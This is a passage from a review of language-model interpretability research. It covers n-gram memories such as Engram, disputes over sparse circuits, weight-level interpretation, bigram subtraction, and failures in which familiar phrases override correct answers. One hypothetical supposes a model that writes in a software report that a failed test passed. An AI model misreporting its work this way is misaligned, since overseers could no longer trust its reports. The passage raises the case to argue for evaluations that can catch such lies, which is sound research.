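Engram's tables store learned vectors rather than counts or probabilities. Its gate tends to open at the end of a familiar phrase, for example at "Great" in "Alexander the Great".

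Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs ("experts") in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used about the same computation per token and were trained on the same text. One had 72 experts per layer. The other had 55 and used 5.7 billion of its parameters for Engram memory.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
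|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The largest gain here is in reasoning, though one might expect a memory to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model uses its early layers to recognize names and fixed phrases, and that a lookup frees those layers for other work. Gao and colleagues hoped to get the same benefit from their bigram table.

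Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When Cheng and colleagues converted each layer's vectors directly into predictions, the early layers of the Engram model were closer to the final prediction than those of the other model. This could be because the memory adds likely next tokens to the stream early on. They also compared the models' activations at the last token of names, and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the other model, out of 30 layers. This shows that the memory gives the model a head start on names, but not that it does so for other text.

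The results on long texts are more convincing. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of the two models that had the same loss before training on long texts. After that training, the Engram model scored 97.0 percent at finding several pieces of information hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2 percent for the other model. A memory of two- and three-token sequences can't find anything thousands of tokens back, so the improvement must come from other parts of the network. On the simplest version of the task, however, the Engram model scored 97.6 percent and the other model 100. *Lngram* (2026) also reports that a related n-gram memory lets a network form deeper representations earlier.

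Cheng and colleagues also switched the memory off in the trained model. The model kept only 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the memory is the model's main store of facts. The memory may instead identify the person or place in a question, with later layers supplying the fact. In either case, switching off this n-gram component removes much more than predictable word pairs. Cheng and colleagues caution that the model never trained without its memory, so switching it off may also cause unrelated damage.

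A network may also learn not to use the memory it is given. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, added hashed n-gram tables to two models called Metis-1.6. During training both models learned to keep the gates almost closed, with average values of at most 0.0031 after pretraining. Deleting the larger model's table, which had 1.77 billion parameters, changed its loss by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer suggests this happened because the models' first layers already combined up to four neighboring tokens and because n-grams that shared a row interfered with each other. Another possible reason is that the gate's value depended only on the residual stream and not on the retrieved vector, so it couldn't reject a bad match while accepting a good one. Cheng and colleagues had found that the choice of gate matters.

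N-gram memory is now used outside experiments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters of Engram memory, which looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model with a similar memory.

### The dispute over sparse circuits

A sparse circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. A researcher who replicated the work of Gao and colleagues in 2026, using models trained on simple stories, found that sparse models usually did have smaller circuits that looked interpretable. But the replication also turned up several signs that the circuits misrepresented the model:

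- The search could find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.
- In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
- Some nodes responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.
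- Some circuits failed on new examples that the full model handled well. In the examples used for the search, two characters always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the first character's pronoun by reversing the second's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both characters had the same gender.

The replication mostly set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in the replication it also gave much larger ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The researcher attributed the fault to the method for extracting circuits and did not conclude that sparse training itself was flawed.

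A researcher who works on splitting networks' weights into simpler components replied that they had seen similar problems. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose removal gives almost any result, because the effects cancel out. The researcher recommended removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes instead, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did to test their explanation of "The princess lost".

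Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits didn't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness, but they have good evidence for some of them. Removing a circuit's nodes makes the full model much worse at the task. They also used one circuit to predict a new failure. This circuit measures how deeply nested a Python list is by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole context. A very long list should dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. That result would be hard to explain if the circuit had nothing to do with how the model works.

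None of this tests the bigram table, which can be found without a search. The dispute is about how to interpret the rest of the network.

### Interpreting individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places, for example by checking whether the current token is "import" or "from".

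To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and kept it at zero everywhere else. The description passed if this undid at least 75 percent of the damage and if doing the reverse undid at most 25 percent. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a description that applied everywhere would explain nothing.

In the strictest test, descriptions had to work reliably across ten new samples of text. They passed for 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 9.6 percent of those from a second sparse model, and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version at the ICML 2026 conference, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These match the results Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim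 got when they tested each description on a single new sample.

Most of the descriptions concern only whether the current token belongs to some set, and hardly any involve tokens more than two or three positions away. Gao and colleagues' standard design includes a bigram table, so supplying bigram statistics separately doesn't seem to make the network's weights respond mainly to distant context.

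This isn't necessarily a failure of the table, because a description shows when a weight matters but not what it does. A weight that matters at quotation marks may help store information about which kind to use later, which no bigram table could do. The programs also couldn't easily express more abstract conditions, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so weights with such roles would have counted as uninterpretable.

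### From specially built models to ordinary ones

An ordinary transformer learns bigrams in the same weights as everything else, and the damage from removing its bigram subnetwork suggests that other computations come to rely on those weights. A model trained with a separate bigram table doesn't need to learn bigrams in its other weights, so it may never develop this dependence. The ease of removing the table therefore doesn't show that bigrams can be cleanly removed from an ordinary model.

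Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They trained theirs only on Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Making a trained network sparse may not have the same effect as training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from trained image models left their circuits with fewer weights but, on average, more nodes.

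Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Long nested lists misled both sparse models and dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, concerning whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says there is no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

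Bridges may also work less well for the sparse model's bigram table than for its other parts, because they connect the two models' residual streams and the table acts outside the stream. A dense model computes its bigram predictions inside the stream, where the sparse model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

A more direct test would be to train two dense transformers that differ only in whether they have a bigram table. If their circuits for the same tasks were similar, findings from the model with the table would be more likely to apply to the one without it. If the circuits differed, the table would have changed the computations researchers wanted to study.

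## Whether the remainder is the part worth interpreting

A model that writes a 1,000-token report on some software may make only one important choice, such as whether to say that a failed test passed. Suppose an explanation of the model matches its predictions exactly at the other 999 positions, but at this one the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.9 and the explanation gives it 0.01. If the model writes "passed", the explanation's surprisal at that token is 4.5 nats higher than the model's, which adds only 0.0045 nats to the average. If the model's average loss is 2 nats and the baseline is uniform guessing at 10.8 nats, the explanation recovers 99.95 percent of the loss even though it fails to predict the lie.

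The fourth premise was that the remainder matters more than the simple statistics and is easier to interpret. Examples like this one are the best argument that it matters more.

### Weighting by loss or by importance

One can score an explanation by its average extra surprisal:

score = sum of (weight × extra surprisal at each token) ÷ sum of weights

A loss-weighted score gives every token a weight of 1, while an importance-weighted score gives more weight to tokens that matter for some purpose, such as detecting deception. Giving "passed" a weight of 1,000 and every other token a weight of 1 raises the score in the example from 0.0045 to 2.25 nats.

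Routine tokens count heavily in loss-weighted scores because there are many of them, and each one the model predicts almost perfectly adds nearly 10.8 nats to the improvement over uniform guessing.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests explanations by their effect on a model's loss. The researchers predicted each SAE feature's activation from a written-out pattern of tokens, rebuilt GPT-2 small's activations from these predictions, and measured the model's loss. The patterns explained more of the model than bigrams alone did. Comparing against bigrams avoids crediting an explanation for what a bigram table could do, but the score still weights all tokens equally.

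Models with similar average loss can also differ greatly in ability. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which has a 4,096-token context, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. The paper concludes that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model understands a long text. DeepSeek's Engram memory barely changed a model's loss but clearly raised its reasoning scores.

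These results show that average loss is a poor measure of importance, but they don't show that the remainder is important. Subtracting a bigram table gives more weight to tokens whose predictions depend on context, and most of those are unimportant too. If the subtraction let us skip 60 percent of the tokens in the software report, the share of important tokens among the rest would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, and we would still need to decide what to look for to find the lie.

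### People are bad at predicting the next token

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in random passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each were about as accurate as the rest. The gap between people and models was much smaller for tokens that are whole words, so unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it.

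In a second experiment, participants gave probabilities instead of single guesses. They saw the true next token beside one that GPT-2 small had generated, and said how likely each was to be the true one. The researchers estimated from these answers that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. They attribute part of the gap to people's poor calibration.

Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a language model has to estimate the probability of all of them. Training therefore rewards a model for learning anything that helps it predict the next token, including features that don't affect whether people find the text coherent.

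Counting alone may even be enough to beat people at predicting the next token. The ∞-gram model favored the correct token 47 percent of the time, though on different text from what people were tested on. But looking up matching passages is of little use for following a new instruction, which supports the view that low loss and useful abilities are different things.

But it also weakens the claim that the remainder is what matters. Much of GPT-3's advantage over people presumably comes from knowledge that no bigram table contains, such as which rare names tend to appear in which kinds of article. That knowledge is part of the remainder, and people write and reason without most of it.

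### When a likely phrase replaces the right answer

The main argument against the premise is that simple statistics can cause failures that people care about. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding follows the same mechanical steps for any sentence, but GPT-4 was much more accurate when the hidden sentence was a likely one. With a shift of 13 places, it correctly decoded 51 percent of likely sentences and 13 percent of unlikely ones. When asked to restore reversed sentences to their original order, it got 97 percent right when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't.

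McCoy and colleagues then changed one word in each of their likely sentences. One of the hidden messages became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". On such sentences, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the familiar version more often than the correct one.

A trigram table would produce the same error, because "of their own" is a common phrase and "of their owl" is not. But the experiments don't isolate n-grams, because they used GPT-2 to estimate how likely each sentence was.

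They explain the errors as a combination of two sources of evidence, the message itself and the model's expectations about text. The less certain the model is about how to decode the message, the more its expectations count. Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the phrase "of their" favors "own" over "owl" by 10,000 to 1, and the encoded letters favor "owl" by 1,000 to 1. In log-odds of "own" over "owl", this gives

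9.2 (from the phrase) − 6.9 (from the letters) = 2.3

so the model favors "own" by 10 to 1 and gets the answer wrong. If we subtract the phrase statistics, only −6.9 is left, which strongly favors "owl". The remainder looks like that of a model that decoded the message correctly. To explain the mistake, we need both numbers.

A defender of subtraction can reply that we have both numbers, because we chose the table and can add it back. Separating them also shows that the model could decode the word but the evidence from decoding was too weak. This reply holds if the network adds a score from the phrase to a score from the letters, but not if one mechanism changes how strongly the other acts.

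### Competition inside the network

Prompts that contradict a memorized fact provide some evidence on how mechanisms compete. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and Pythia models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and checked whether they answered "London" or "Warsaw". The answer depended strongly on how often the country and the false capital occurred in the training data. The researchers also found attention heads that promoted one answer or the other. They got a model to give the answer from the prompt 88 percent of the time by changing the strength of a single head.

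*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traces a similar conflict to a few attention heads in GPT-2 small. Two of them strongly favored the memorized fact, and switching both off reduced the share of prompts on which the model gave that fact from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. These two heads mainly attended to the false answer in the prompt, whereas heads that retrieve the fact might be expected to attend to the subject of the sentence. Earlier research had found that the same two heads suppress copying.

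So the memorized answer, "Warsaw," gains partly because these heads suppress its competitor, "London." Subtracting a table that favors "Warsaw" would leave the heads' effect on "London" in the remainder, where it would look like unexplained suppression of copying. Facts about capitals aren't simple statistics in the sense used here, but an n-gram prediction could benefit in the same way when heads suppress its competitors.

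### Larger models and reasoning models

The first results suggested that larger and better models don't stop making these mistakes. If they did, the case for studying the competition would be weaker. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports a contest for tasks on which language models do worse as their training loss improves. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. In one winning task, Memo Trap, an example prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. In another winning task, a prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models tended to be worse at using the new definition.

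Here a lower loss came with a stronger tendency to produce familiar text. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all eleven either recovered or stayed flat.

Training models to reason also helped. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The researchers suggest that likely text could have an advantage when the model writes its reasoning, and again if it chooses between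 several lines of reasoning.

Reasoning step by step doesn't remove the effect in ordinary models either. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 still decoded likely messages better than unlikely ones when it worked one letter at a time. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could evidently do the steps. A bias toward likely words is therefore a good candidate for explaining its errors with letters.

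By 2025 the inverse-scaling tasks were mostly easy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that on most of them, longer reasoning either helped o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 or made little difference. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

Language models still often fail when a familiar puzzle is changed. One old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days, and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that no trick is needed. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 such pairs. The models were right on 84.9 percent of the original riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, while people scored 50.5 and 80.5 percent. The more completely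 a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

All nine models answered with their thinking modes off, which probably made the results worse, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91 percent right across both kinds of riddle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models that do think before answering gave the original puzzle's solution to an altered puzzle about a fifth of the time.

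### A question about a car wash

The clearest measurement of such a competition comes from a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the question to seven open-weight models and varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. At each distance they measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive".

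In every model, the two curves had nearly the same shape. The need to bring the car lowered the log-odds of walking by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. In six of the seven models, this wasn't enough to overcome the preference for walking short distances, and they didn't switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it had only a weak preference for walking.

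This is about the best case for subtraction, because the two influences seem to be additive. Subtracting the coffee-shop curve would leave the effect of the car as a nearly constant number. But we can't predict from that number whether the model will answer correctly. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the smaller shifts, at 2.5, and was the only model to get the question right.

The researchers also tested ten models on 100 pairs of scenarios in which changing a few words reverses the best choice, for instance by replacing a couch with a lamp that is easy to carry. Claude Opus 4.6 always followed the constraint when it applied, but also followed it in 18 percent of the cases where it didn't. Tests that only include cases where the constraint applies would miss this error.

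### Are n-grams to blame?

The preference for walking short distances is a learned rule of thumb, and the riddles are memorized texts. Neither is a bigram statistic, so these failures are only indirect evidence about the mechanisms the proposal would subtract.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, directly compared wrong tokens in the written reasoning of OLMo 2 13B with n-grams in its training text, which is public. For each wrong token, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that the wrong token also followed in the training text. They then measured the rank correlation between how likely the model considered each of its top 20 candidates and how often that candidate followed the run in the training text. A high correlation suggests that the model was following a common phrase. It was 0.81 in one case where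 the model miscounted the fruits in a list and wrote that one of them was "appearing 5 times".

They calculated similar scores for associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. Depending on the task, the common-phrase score was the highest of the three for 44 to 67 percent of the wrong tokens. If the three were equally influential, we would expect it to be highest for about a third.

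These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether removing the n-gram influence would make the model answer correctly. The same influences also help on ordinary problems, where correct reasoning steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, although incorrect steps had higher scores on unusual versions of the problems. Familiar text seems to be a good guide until the problem departs from it. Subtracting n-grams and then ignoring them is therefore risky, because the interesting question is when a model stops relying on them.

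### Is the remainder easier to interpret?

The remainder is probably not just noise, since separately trained networks seem to agree on much of what simple statistics leave unexplained. But we can't infer from this agreement what form the remainder takes.

Suppose two models both have a loss of 3 nats, and a bigram table has a loss of 5.5. A single copying mechanism might account for the whole 2.5-nat difference in one model, while the other might need 2,500 mechanisms that save 0.001 nats each. The first model would be much easier to interpret, even though the bigram table fits both equally well.

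Real models are probably closer to the second case. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 components to robustly explain a single prediction of a small model. Results about one mechanism also may not carry over to similar prompts. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski and Thakur (2025) reproduced the main findings about heads that handle memorized and contradictory facts. But they found that the original method of changing the outcome by altering a few heads didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original dataset, and its success varied with the model and the wording of the prompt.

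The remainder might be harder to interpret than the statistics. People can read a bigram table and see at once why "Obama" follows "Barack". Shlegeris and colleagues warn interpretability researchers to expect a language model to represent more about a text than they know themselves. Some of the remainder may be regularities in text that people don't notice and have no names for.

Subtraction can reduce the work of interpretation. Subtracting a token lookup table, for instance, spares researchers from interpreting many of an SAE's single-token features, which saves time even if the remaining features are no easier to understand.

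### Building up from a bigram subnetwork

Chang and Bergen propose the opposite of subtraction, which is to start with a network that makes only bigram predictions and add circuits to it one at a time. They contrast two tests of a circuit C. Suppose the full model has the behavior f₀ and the circuit is supposed to contribute f₁. Then

full model without C should do f₀ − f₁

This tests whether the circuit is necessary. The second test uses a minimal network whose behavior g is already understood:

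minimal network with C should do g + f₁

This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Chang and Bergen note that both tests require a sensible way to add or subtract behaviors, which may not always exist.

Researchers often use an empty network as the minimal network to which they add a circuit. A bigram subnetwork has the advantage of making a known prediction for every input, so any change after adding the circuit is easy to see. It also contains few other features that the circuit could depend on without our noticing. Such hidden dependence is a problem when we study a circuit inside the full model.

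In the story about Barack Keller, the bigram subnetwork alone should predict "Obama" after "Barack". If we add an induction circuit, made up of an induction head and the earlier head it depends on, the score of "Keller" should rise wherever the name has already occurred, while predictions for words that haven't occurred should stay close to the bigram table. If "Keller" doesn't rise, the two heads depend on something else in the full model. Subtracting bigram log-probabilities can't test whether the two heads are enough, because it leaves the rest of the model in place. Adding heads to the bigram subnetwork also keeps both predictions in the network, so we could study how it chooses between "Obama" and "Keller", then add a head that suppresses copying and see what changes.

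Chang and Bergen released their subnetworks so that researchers could try this, but their paper doesn't add any circuits. Gao and colleagues came close to the idea with their weight-sparse models, in which each circuit does its task on top of a bigram table. But they found the circuits separately and didn't combine them into a larger network.

Building up from a bigram subnetwork also has problems. The subnetwork keeps so few of the model's weights that a circuit added to it would receive very different inputs from those it had during training. If the circuit failed, we wouldn't know whether we had misunderstood it or deprived it of its usual input. We could add more weights until it worked, but the search for those weights might create the behavior instead of finding it. And if the remainder consists of thousands of small mechanisms, adding them one at a time would take as long as interpreting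 each one.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop adding circuits. Chang and Bergen suggest aiming to shrink the performance gap between the built-up network and the full model. If researchers measure that gap by average loss, they will add the circuits for common tokens first, and the network could come very close to the full model's loss before it contains anything that determines whether the model reports a failed test.
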